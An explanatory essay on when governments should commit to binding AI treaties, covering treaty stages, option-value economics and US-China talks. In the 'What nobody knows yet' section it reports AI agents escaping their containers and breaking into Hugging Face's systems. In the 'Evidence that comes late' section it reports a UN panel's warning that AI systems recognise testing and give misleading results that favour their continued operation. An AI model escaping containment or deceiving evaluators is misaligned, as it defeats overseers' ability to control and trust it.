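# When to Make Binding International Commitments on AI

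## What is being committed to, and what "when" means

Binding international commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) are obligations that states or companies accept under treaty, law or contract, with legal consequences if they break them. Few exist, and most proposals concern the very large AI models that a handful of companies, mainly American and Chinese, train in data centres of specialised chips. "Frontier training" means training at or near the largest scale and highest capability of the day, and "compute" means the chips and data centres it needs.

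A government considering such a commitment has to judge the terms and decide when to commit. Waiting gives it more information about the technology and the other parties. But in the meantime companies sink money into data centres, one country may pull ahead, and a leader who would have signed last year may no longer see a reason to.

### What makes a commitment binding

A treaty binds the states that consent to it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules, and many governments that never joined it accept most of them as custom. A state that breaches a treaty must stop and repair the damage, and if the breach is serious enough, the other parties may suspend the treaty. Breaking a voluntary pledge has no such consequences. For example, no court could enforce the safety commitments that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

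Companies are not parties to treaties between states, so a treaty applies to them through the laws their governments pass to carry it out. Companies can also bind themselves directly by contract, and the other party can sue if they break it.

A commitment can be binding and still hard to enforce. In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) points out that even sanctions depend on states being willing to carry them out. Bayer argues that an international body can compel cooperation only if it controls a bottleneck. For example, the International Monetary Fund has money to lend, and ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, can disable a domain. Bayer doubts that compute, data or code could be such a bottleneck for AI, because others can build, steal or copy them. This argument is stronger for code than for the most advanced chips, which few firms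 can make.

### Five dates

Calls to commit "now" or "later" conflate at least five dates: the opening of talks, signature, ratification, entry into force, and the day from which any limits apply. These dates can be far apart, as they are for the only binding treaty devoted to AI in general. That treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU).

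Opening treaty talks does not commit states to a result. Talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty began in 2022. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Council's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, spent two years on the text. Ministers adopted it in May 2024.

The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. A state that signs declares that it intends to join. Under the Vienna Convention, it must then avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry the treaty out.

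Ratification is the formal consent to be bound, and in most countries parliament has to approve it. The EU signed on the first day and ratified twenty months later, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). North Macedonia has also signed, but its officials still have to analyse the treaty and bring national law into line with it before they ratify (Meta.mk, *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*).

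A treaty enters into force when it starts to bind those who have ratified it. Under the Council of Europe's published rule, this treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification arrived on 16 June, the wait would end on 16 September and the treaty would take effect on 1 October.

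A treaty's limits can start to apply years after it enters into force. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases was adopted in 1997 and entered into force in 2005, but its first limits covered emissions from 2008 to 2012. The Vienna Convention also allows states to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

For frontier training, the last date is the one that matters, because nobody has to train differently until then. If a government promises to "commit" within a year and means that it will sign, the limits may still be three or four years away.

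### What the parties would agree to

The proposals differ considerably in what they would require. Limits on frontier training would forbid or slow the largest training runs. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, has drafted an agreement against premature superintelligence that would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model.

In a shared compute pool, members buy machines together and divide the time on them. The EU and a number of European states have done this with supercomputers since 2018 through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. In a joint training project, members also build a model together and have to agree on who may use it. No group of states has built a frontier model this way. Advocates of such a project usually point to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded under a 1953 convention.

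Other agreements would divide the proceeds of AI development without restricting it. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they reached an extraordinary size, such as one per cent of the world's output.

Common certification standards set out how to test a system and what counts as a pass. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted one for benchmarking general-purpose AI models in March 2025. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort to turn it into a working test system. Such a standard is voluntary until a law or a contract refers to it, but the people who write the tests still strongly influence what the industry will treat as safe.

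These arrangements also burden their members at different times. A training limit restricts its members from the day it applies. Members of a compute pool pay years before they can use it, while a promise to share profits costs nothing until somebody makes a profit. Whether two countries should commit early may therefore depend on whether they are considering a training limit or a profit-sharing deal.

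### What nobody knows yet

Nobody knows how dangerous AI systems will be. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, describes an incident in the spring of 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's software agents escaped their digital containers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, without human prompting. Trager also cites a leading scientist at Anthropic who thinks AI could kill every human within the next decade. President Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A training limit will seem a small sacrifice for safety to someone who shares the scientist's fear, but mostly a waste to someone who shares Trump's view.

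The speed of progress is just as uncertain. Work on the Council of Europe convention began months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the time the text was ready for signature, AI companies were selling a different kind of product. If progress had stalled in 2022, four years would have been an acceptable time to spend on a treaty.

Bargaining also depends on who is expected to lead, since a state that is confident of winning has little reason to accept limits. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind". He also noted that Chinese firms order few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that they may buy under licence. But few orders could also mean that Chinese chips are becoming good enough.

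Finally, it is unclear how well anyone could verify compliance. A treaty on training would probably require inspectors to know where the chips are. Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* reports that the United States already tries to keep its best chips out of China, and that in December Congress summoned Jensen Huang, until recently Nvidia's chief executive, over concerns that China got them anyway. Treaty inspectors would need better records of where chips are than this effort provides.

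Governments will learn who leads in AI simply by waiting, but verification will improve only if somebody builds and tests the methods. Governments could start that work before they agree on anything else.

A government can bind itself too early to the wrong terms, such as a cap on computation that engineers soon get round with more efficient methods. It can also bind itself too late, when the dangerous systems already exist or the leading state no longer needs a deal. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that fatal AI mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Parties can amend or leave a bad treaty, although those who benefit from the old terms will resist, but they cannot undo a catastrophe by changing a treaty afterwards.

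A state can commit, wait, or commit conditionally. A conditional commitment takes effect only if something else happens, such as enough other states joining or a test showing that models have reached a given capability. The Council of Europe's threshold is a simple example, since the first state to ratify has no obligations under the treaty until four others have ratified. Bayer instead proposes committing in stages, with all states first signing a narrow agreement on AI systems that escape human control and adding optional protocols on other subjects later.

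### What exists in December 2026

The Council of Europe convention commits its parties to principles such as privacy, transparency, human oversight and non-discrimination. Parties must assess the risks of AI systems and provide remedies where a system violates human rights. The exemptions are wide. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* explains that the convention covers public bodies and companies that act for them, while each state decides how far to apply the obligations to other private firms. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Article 3 also excludes national defence and most research and development on systems not yet in use, so a company could train the world's largest model without being covered by the convention.

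The treaty sets no sanctions, and a party can withdraw by giving notice. States that join will be legally bound to do what they promised, but they promised rather little, and nothing that would restrain frontier training. Computer Weekly reports that Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, concluded that the treaty is not especially binding because states opt in. As a point of law, that goes too far, because states opt in to every treaty.

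By 15 June 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Canada and Japan, but not China. The latest signature in the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, is Albania's, from the same day. The register gives a ratification date for the EU but no date of entry into force, which suggests that the convention still lacked the ratifications it needed. The United States signed under Biden, but Trump has since declared that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so US ratification looks very unlikely.

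The United Nations has two newer institutions, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. One is a 40-member scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested groups, which first convened in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in 2027. Neither can make binding rules. Stokel-Walker reports that days before the July meetings, the panel warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. In Geneva, Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the ITU, called binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the present political climate. The American and Chinese presidents met later, in the autumn, but Trager, writing in December, also sees little hope at the moment of a binding treaty between the two countries on the pace of AI.

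Those two countries now talk about AI regularly. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, though Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, since the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). After their September summit in Washington, a White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general) and a channel for reporting incidents (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It was not clear which incidents would count or what each side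 would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day but did not describe them or give a date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.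 TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

An oral promise can bind a state. In 1933 an international court ruled that Norway was bound by a spoken assurance its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. But the parties must intend to create a legal obligation, and two governments that describe the same conversation so differently have given little evidence of that intent.

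The talks have also avoided frontier training. Before Shenzhen, Bessent's aims included sharing good practice on testing advanced models, but not limiting the models themselves, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the September talks did not cover sales of advanced chips, and both presidents have resisted calls to slow development, as ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, the presidents' backing will produce "a channel rather than a process".

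Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an "accord" on common AI standards at the following summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, few people know what form the accord would take, and Burnham will probably start with private talks.

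## The value of waiting for more information

A government can often join a treaty later, but once it joins, it may struggle to leave or to recover what it has spent. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", a concept they first developed for decisions about wild land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered when a society should build on a wilderness whose future value is uncertain. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, but people who leave it alone can still build later. If they will learn more about its value in the meantime, they can use that information to decide, so leaving it alone is worth more than a comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests. This holds even for decision-makers who are indifferent to risk. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same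 year.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to companies deciding when to buy equipment or launch a product. A company that invests today gives up the chance to see how the market develops first, and it should count that loss as part of the investment's cost. With plausible numbers, it may do best to wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

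*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) uses this theory to argue against passing AI laws quickly. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, treats a regulator's unused powers as an option. A regulator who waits can see where the problems are before writing a rule, instead of having to guess. A new rule should therefore do enough good to make up for the lost flexibility.

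Rinehart had American state bills in mind, and delaying those leaves plenty of law in force, including more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI. Governments that put off a treaty on frontier training have no comparable body of international law to rely on. Rinehart also holds that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. That may be right for a danger that builds slowly, but detecting a system that has already escaped human control permanently helps little.

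### A worked example

Suppose that AI development will cause a harm of 100 with probability 0.4 unless states agree to limit it. The agreement prevents the harm completely, but its members lose 30 by complying. If they commit now, they avoid an average harm of 40 and lose 30, so their net gain is 10.

If governments wait until they know whether the danger is real, they can sign only if it is. With probability 0.4, they sign and gain 70 (the avoided harm of 100 minus the cost of 30). Otherwise they don't sign, and they neither gain nor lose anything. Waiting is therefore worth 28 on average. That is 18 more than committing now, because governments avoid the cost of 30 in the 60% of cases where the danger isn't real (0.6 × 30 = 18).

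But the chance to agree may disappear during the wait, for instance because one country has pulled too far ahead to accept limits. If this happens with probability q, waiting is worth only 28 × (1 − q), which is more than 10 as long as q is below about 64%. In this example, governments could be right to wait even if they were somewhat more likely than not to lose the treaty altogether.

The result depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm is 1,000 and everything else stays the same, committing now is worth 370 and waiting is worth 388. Waiting still saves only 18, because it can only avoid the cost of an unnecessary agreement. But missing a needed agreement does far more damage than before, so waiting is better only if q is below about 5%. In general, for a harm H with probability p and an agreement that costs C, the break-even value of q is C(1 − p) divided by p(H − C), provided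 the agreement is worth signing in the first place.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes two quantities that people call option value. The first, which grew out of Arrow and Fisher's work, is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait (18 in the original example). The second, which Dixit and Pindyck use, is the value of being free to wait, after subtracting the losses from delay. If delay did damage of 12, the second measure would fall to 6, while the first would stay at 18. An argument for delay that relies on the first measure therefore leaves out the losses from delay.

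### What waiting has to deliver

The example assumes that waiting reveals the whole truth. If waiting instead produces a study that is right 80% of the time, states that follow the study gain 18.8 on average. They should then accept at most a 47% risk of losing the chance by waiting, down from 64%.

If the study is right only 60% of the time, they gain nothing by waiting. Even after a reassuring result, the probability of danger would still be 31%. The agreement is worth signing at any probability above 30%, so they would sign whatever the study found. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis for environmental policy, makes the general point that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance.

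If the danger is real, it may also cause harm before states know about it, and an agreement would then come too late. Suppose there is a 40% risk of this and a separate 40% risk that the chance to agree disappears. Waiting is then worth 28 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 10, which is no better than committing now. With only one of these risks, waiting would still be better.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the interim risk with a regulator who has to set rules for an AI company before anyone knows how well safety research works. The regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below about 1% and, to keep a foreign rival from catching up, that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late. The scenario starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed,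 this progression takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans lose control for good. These figures are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements.

To stay under the ceiling, the company's safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. If the research works as well as the scenario assumes, this takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to it. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the original 18 plus 12 months of permitted delay. If the research works only slightly more than half as well as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

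Gan sees an advantage in waiting, because researchers may make faster progress once they have better models. However, a late pause cannot remove the risks that people have already run. A company that first concentrates on safety research and then resumes development at the original pace can cut the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if that research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator knew that safety research worked as well as the scenario assumes, another version of the plan would reduce this loss to about 4%.

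Better information is therefore quite valuable in Gan's scenario, mainly when it concerns safety research. A government could fund efforts to get more of that information and still restrict development while it waits for the results.

### Irreversibility on both sides

Option value favours the step that is easier to undo, which is not necessarily inaction. In Arrow and Fisher's example, that meant postponing development. The same reasoning could lead governments to hold back the largest training runs until they know more. Rinehart reaches the opposite conclusion by treating the rule as hard to reverse. Both the technology and the treaty may be hard to reverse, and the case for waiting depends on which is harder.

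*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology whose effects people learn about by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up may lock in a danger before anyone recognises it, while letting time pass delays the benefits. The company in charge may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period, gives the regulator the best protection against the worst case. The regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in and never has a reason to abandon the policy.

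This distinction matters because postponing a treaty does not stop the technology. Much of what governments learn during the delay comes from companies that are scaling up, which carries risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can also impose a speed limit on the company, whereas nobody can impose one on both the United States and China, so the two countries would have to agree to it.

Treaties can be hard to undo as well, and a country that has slowed its own developers may not regain the lost ground. In the worked example, the states cannot recover any of the 30 they spend. If they could leave and recover half of it once the danger turned out not to be real, committing now would be worth 19 instead of 10, and waiting would be better only if q were below 32%. If they could recover all of it, committing and waiting would both be worth 28, and any risk of losing the chance to commit would be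 a reason to sign now. Exit clauses therefore affect when a state should commit as well as what it commits to.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that, in realistic calculations by climate economists, the persistence of carbon dioxide usually outweighs the value of waiting, which supports an early carbon tax. Waiting can still be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly.

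AI resembles climate in one respect, since a company that has published a model for anyone to download cannot get the copies back. But climate scientists have good measurements of how long carbon dioxide stays in the air, and there are no comparable figures for AI. A government can also repeal a carbon tax more easily than it can recover a lost lead in AI. The climate result shows that irreversible harm can outweigh the value of waiting, but governments cannot use it to determine whether the same is true for AI.

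Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to develop a piece of land. But states could set a training limit at many levels, which makes the mathematics harder. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the preference for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. A state that fears any loss of income today might therefore reject a cautious limit even if it expects to learn a lot.

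### When two countries decide separately

In the worked example, the states decide together. In reality, each state also has a reason to wait to see whether another will pay. Elsayyad and Morath (2013) modelled this in *Technology Transfers for Climate Change*, with two countries and two periods. Each country can pay for climate protection in either period, and both benefit from the total. At first neither knows how much protection is worth to it, but by the second period both know. Protection costs more per unit in the second period because some damage is hard to repair, and they measure irreversibility by the size of this increase.

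Both countries wait if delay raises the cost of protection only a little, and both want full protection early if delay raises it a lot. In between, one country pays for some protection early and the other may pay for more later. Even when both want early action, only the country that wants more of it pays, and the other benefits without paying.

The thresholds depend on what the countries expect. Suppose protection is equally likely to be worth anything between zero and some maximum to each country. Elsayyad and Morath's conditions then imply that both wait unless delay at least doubles the cost, and the middle range disappears. A country on its own would buy some protection early if delay raised the cost at all, since it would have to buy the first units eventually. But with two countries, each hopes the other will turn out to care more and pay instead.

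The comparison with AI works for efforts that add up, such as safety research anyone can use, but not for limits on frontier training. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so one country's cuts help even if the other does nothing. But if only one of the two leading countries stops its largest training runs, the other can still build the dangerous system, and the country that stopped has given up its position. The middle case, which partly protects the climate, might achieve almost nothing for AI. Elsayyad and Morath also study countries that act separately, whereas a binding treaty could make each country's obligations conditional on the other's.

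The paper's main result is more encouraging. If one country pays for a technology that makes early protection cheaper and shares it, the other may stop waiting and contribute now. The first country can then pay less overall than if it had not invested. This usually requires the technology to cut current costs by a larger proportion than future costs. A government that developed cheap verification methods and shared them freely might similarly bring about an earlier training agreement.

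### Precaution

Under the precautionary principle in international law, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, covers only cost-effective measures.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle is now part of general international law. Together with the right to life, they say, it obliges states to regulate the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal content. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether it was a general rule of international law. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a state might meet its obligation through national laws, and the obligation does not determine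 when governments should sign a treaty.

Economists also accept that people should sometimes act before they are sure. In the worked example with a harm of 1,000, an agreement that costs 30 is worth having if the chance of that harm is above 3%. This matters because most experts who warn of human extinction do not claim that it is highly probable, as Druzin and colleagues point out.

But states also have more reason to wait when the danger is less likely. If its probability is 5%, the agreement is still worth signing, but waiting is better as long as the risk of losing the chance to sign is below 59%, because the states would probably not need the protection. Someone who thinks that extinction is a thousand times worse, a harm of a million, would wait only if that risk were below 0.1%. Two governments could therefore agree on the probability of a disaster and the burden of an agreement but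 still disagree about whether to wait, because they disagree about how bad the disaster would be.

### Evidence that comes late or settles nothing

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its July report that evidence may arrive too late. It calls this an "evidence dilemma" and attributes it to the speed of AI development. The panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would have grown 11- to 64-fold in the two years it took to negotiate the text of the Council of Europe convention.

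A government that waits for better tests may also end up with less reliable ones. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. In the worked example, this would make the study less accurate while the risk of losing the chance to agree rose. When the United Nations (2026) released the report, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urged leaders to act without delay.

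The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not recommend policies, and the dilemma it describes is also a problem for early action, since early limits may be the wrong ones. The panel's finding supports obligations that produce evidence, such as independent testing, more clearly than any particular cap on training. The panel plans its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

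More evidence may also fail to produce agreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work, and finds that experts expect this sooner than they used to. In one large survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Yet people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often still disagree widely about the dates and the risks.

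Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, conclude that the uncertainty may not resolve before governments have to make important decisions. They suggest that governments choose in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or carrying out more than half of AI research.

Waiting for more information is useful to a government if that information could change its decision. A single alarming test result might do that even if experts still disagreed. But a government that cannot name any result that would change its mind gains no option value by waiting, so it needs another reason to delay, such as the burden of the agreement.

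### Paying to learn

States can also spend money to learn faster. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares this with committing now and with waiting, using a model of a company deciding whether to adopt AI. The company can install an AI system throughout its business now, wait a period, or run a pilot. Full installation earns money immediately but ties the company to a system that may capture only part of later improvements. Waiting costs nothing and keeps the company's options open, but the company learns nothing about using AI in its own business. A pilot costs money and earns none, but the company will be better at using AI if it later adopts it.

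In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the skills it builds exceeds its cost, so uncertainty alone does not justify one. Faster progress in AI can make pilots more attractive and full installation less attractive, because a company that installs today's system may be unable to benefit from much of that progress. If the company can easily replace parts of the system, this drawback is smaller and early installation may be best.

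The model concerns firms, not treaties, and it leaves out competition between firms. Still, governments could run pilots too. The United States and China could try out inspection methods at a few data centres without limiting any training. If such a trial lowered the later cost of an agreement in the worked example from 30 to 20, because the inspectors had learned how to do their work, waiting would be worth 32 instead of 28. The trial would therefore be worthwhile if it cost less than 4. It would be worth more if it also kept the two sides talking and so reduced the risk of losing the chance to agree.

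A trial of inspections would not make AI safer while it lasted, and governments could use it as an excuse to put off a decision. They would also have to choose the site carefully, since a trial in an old data centre with a few thousand chips might teach inspectors little about the sites where companies train frontier models. Inspectors who learn to count a rival state's chips would also learn where those chips are, a risk that a company does not face when it tests software in its own offices.

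## Agreeing before the winner and the size of the danger are known

More information can also make agreement harder. In 1985 the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people accept fair rules more readily when they don't know how the rules will affect them. The political scientist Oran Young later applied this idea, the "veil of uncertainty", to environmental treaties. *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad, 2003) contrasts Young's view with that of Richard Cooper, who studied public health agreements and concluded that countries rarely cooperate until they are sure of the benefits.

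Young and Cooper could both be right, because they had different kinds of ignorance in mind. Young was thinking of countries that don't know which of them will gain or lose, and Cooper of countries that don't know whether cooperation will do any good. With AI, governments don't know who will lead or how large the danger is. Not knowing who will lead is a fairly strong reason to agree early, and a much stronger one than not knowing the size of the danger.

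### Sharing the winnings before anyone has won

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers a deal that the United States and China could make before either has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The deal would cover the case where one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They could promise now to divide the resources that the winner would otherwise take, because after winning it would no longer have a reason to share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) had already argued that both countries should prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

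In the Forethought example, each country has 10 units of resources today. The winner of the race will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1. If the odds are even, each country would get about 5,000 units on average by racing, the same as from an equal split, but racing could leave it with only 1.

To account for this, the paper uses logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to a country. On this scale, 1 unit has a value of 0 and 10,000 units have a value of 4. An even gamble between them has a value of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each country should therefore accept any guaranteed share above 100, and an equal split gives it 5,000. The two minimum shares add up to 200, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over.

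If the United States has a probability p of winning, racing is worth 4p to the United States and 4(1 − p) to China. An equal split is worth about 3.7 to each, the logarithm of 5,000. The United States prefers the split if p is below about 92%, and China prefers it if p is above about 8%. Outside this range, the favourite insists on more than half. Unless one side is certain to win, both prefer some division to racing, but that division becomes very lopsided as one side's chance of winning approaches 100%.

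| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

### What the two countries lose by waiting

As the countries learn who is likely to win, the surplus shrinks on average. Suppose the odds are even today, but in a year one country will turn out to have a 90% chance of winning. Whichever country that is, the surplus will then fall from 9,800 to 6,016.

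The same happens if the odds start uneven. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning now and news will move it to either 65% or 95%, the surplus will be 9,577 at 65% or 3,688 at 95%. The average is about 6,630, compared with 8,409 today.

The Forethought paper proves this in general. Today's estimate of p must equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, because if both countries expected it to rise, they would already have raised it. The surplus is a concave function of p, so its graph bends downwards everywhere, and a move towards even odds adds less than an equal move away from them subtracts.

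The shrinking surplus makes delay look worse than it is, however, because it compares a deal with a race, and countries that wait may still make a deal later. They would then have the same 10,000 units to divide, but would divide them differently. Suppose each country always receives its minimum plus half the surplus. In the example with even odds today, the favourite would get about 6,989 units after the news and the other country 3,011. Neither country knows today which it will be, so waiting is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 4,587 units, only 8% less than the 5,000 it could have now.

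Waiting is worth much less if the later deal might not happen. With a 10% chance that talks fail and the countries race, its value is only about 3,130. The main reason to sign early is therefore the risk that there will be no deal later.

A country that is already ahead may still want to wait. If the countries always split the surplus evenly, the leading country can expect better terms later, while the weaker country wants to sign now. But the weaker country can offer the leading one a larger share for signing early, and both can then do better than by waiting.

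### Do the countries see the same odds?

An equal split can appeal to two countries even if they disagree about the odds. If each thought it had an 80% chance of winning, each would still accept anything above 1,585 units. But their disagreement weakens the argument for signing early, which depends on neither side expecting the odds to move in its favour. A government that thinks its rival is too optimistic will expect that rival to settle for less after seeing more evidence.

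*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who would offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States "will decisively win". If the United States had a 99% chance of winning, China would accept almost any terms. But a government that follows this advice has to reach that position first, and until then it risks falling so far behind that it must accept almost any terms its rival offers.

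The United States probably has better odds of winning than China at present. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and warns that countries' incentives to sign may be sensitive to this gap. Nobody knows how to convert a seven-month lead into a chance of winning. If it gave the United States a 70% or 80% chance, an equal split would still suit both countries under Forethought's assumptions.

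Uncertainty may also frighten governments into racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions both pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power and the fear of being overtaken by rivals. A government that can't tell how far ahead its rival is may spend more on its own programme before it considers a treaty. The Forethought model leaves this out because its countries can't change their odds by trying harder.

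### How much do they fear losing?

The result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. With square-root utility, which makes countries somewhat less averse to risk, the 50-50 gamble is worth about 2,550 units instead of 100. An equal split then suits both countries only if each has between about a 30% and 70% chance of winning, so a country with an 80% chance would refuse it. At even odds, a country that cared only about its average resources would gain nothing from an equal split.

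Nobody has measured how willing governments are to take gambles of this size. A population might strongly prefer a guaranteed half of the future to an even chance of losing everything, while its leader is confident and willing to take the risk.

The model also assumes that each country cares only about its own share. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably devote more of its talent and capital to military uses and might take a commanding lead. Someone who believes this won't expect an equal split of AI to keep power equal.

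On the other hand, the race itself may be dangerous, which makes a deal more attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a country with an 80% chance of winning might still want to join a treaty, given plausible values for the risk of catastrophe and the benefits of victory. If it did not want to join, the trailing country could offer concessions.

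Forethought's numbers can illustrate this. Suppose a race carries a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both countries with 1 unit. A country that would otherwise have an 80% chance of winning then has a 64% chance, and the least it would accept in a deal falls from 1,585 units to 363. This assumes the deal prevents the disaster. A promise to share the winnings might give both sides less reason to hurry, but it wouldn't limit anyone's training.

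### Would the winner pay?

The countries would have to believe that the winner will share when nobody can force it to. The Forethought paper suggests that they could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, install AI systems that enforce the terms even against their owners, or build a joint force to police the deal. The author is unsure whether any of this would work, but more hopeful than not.

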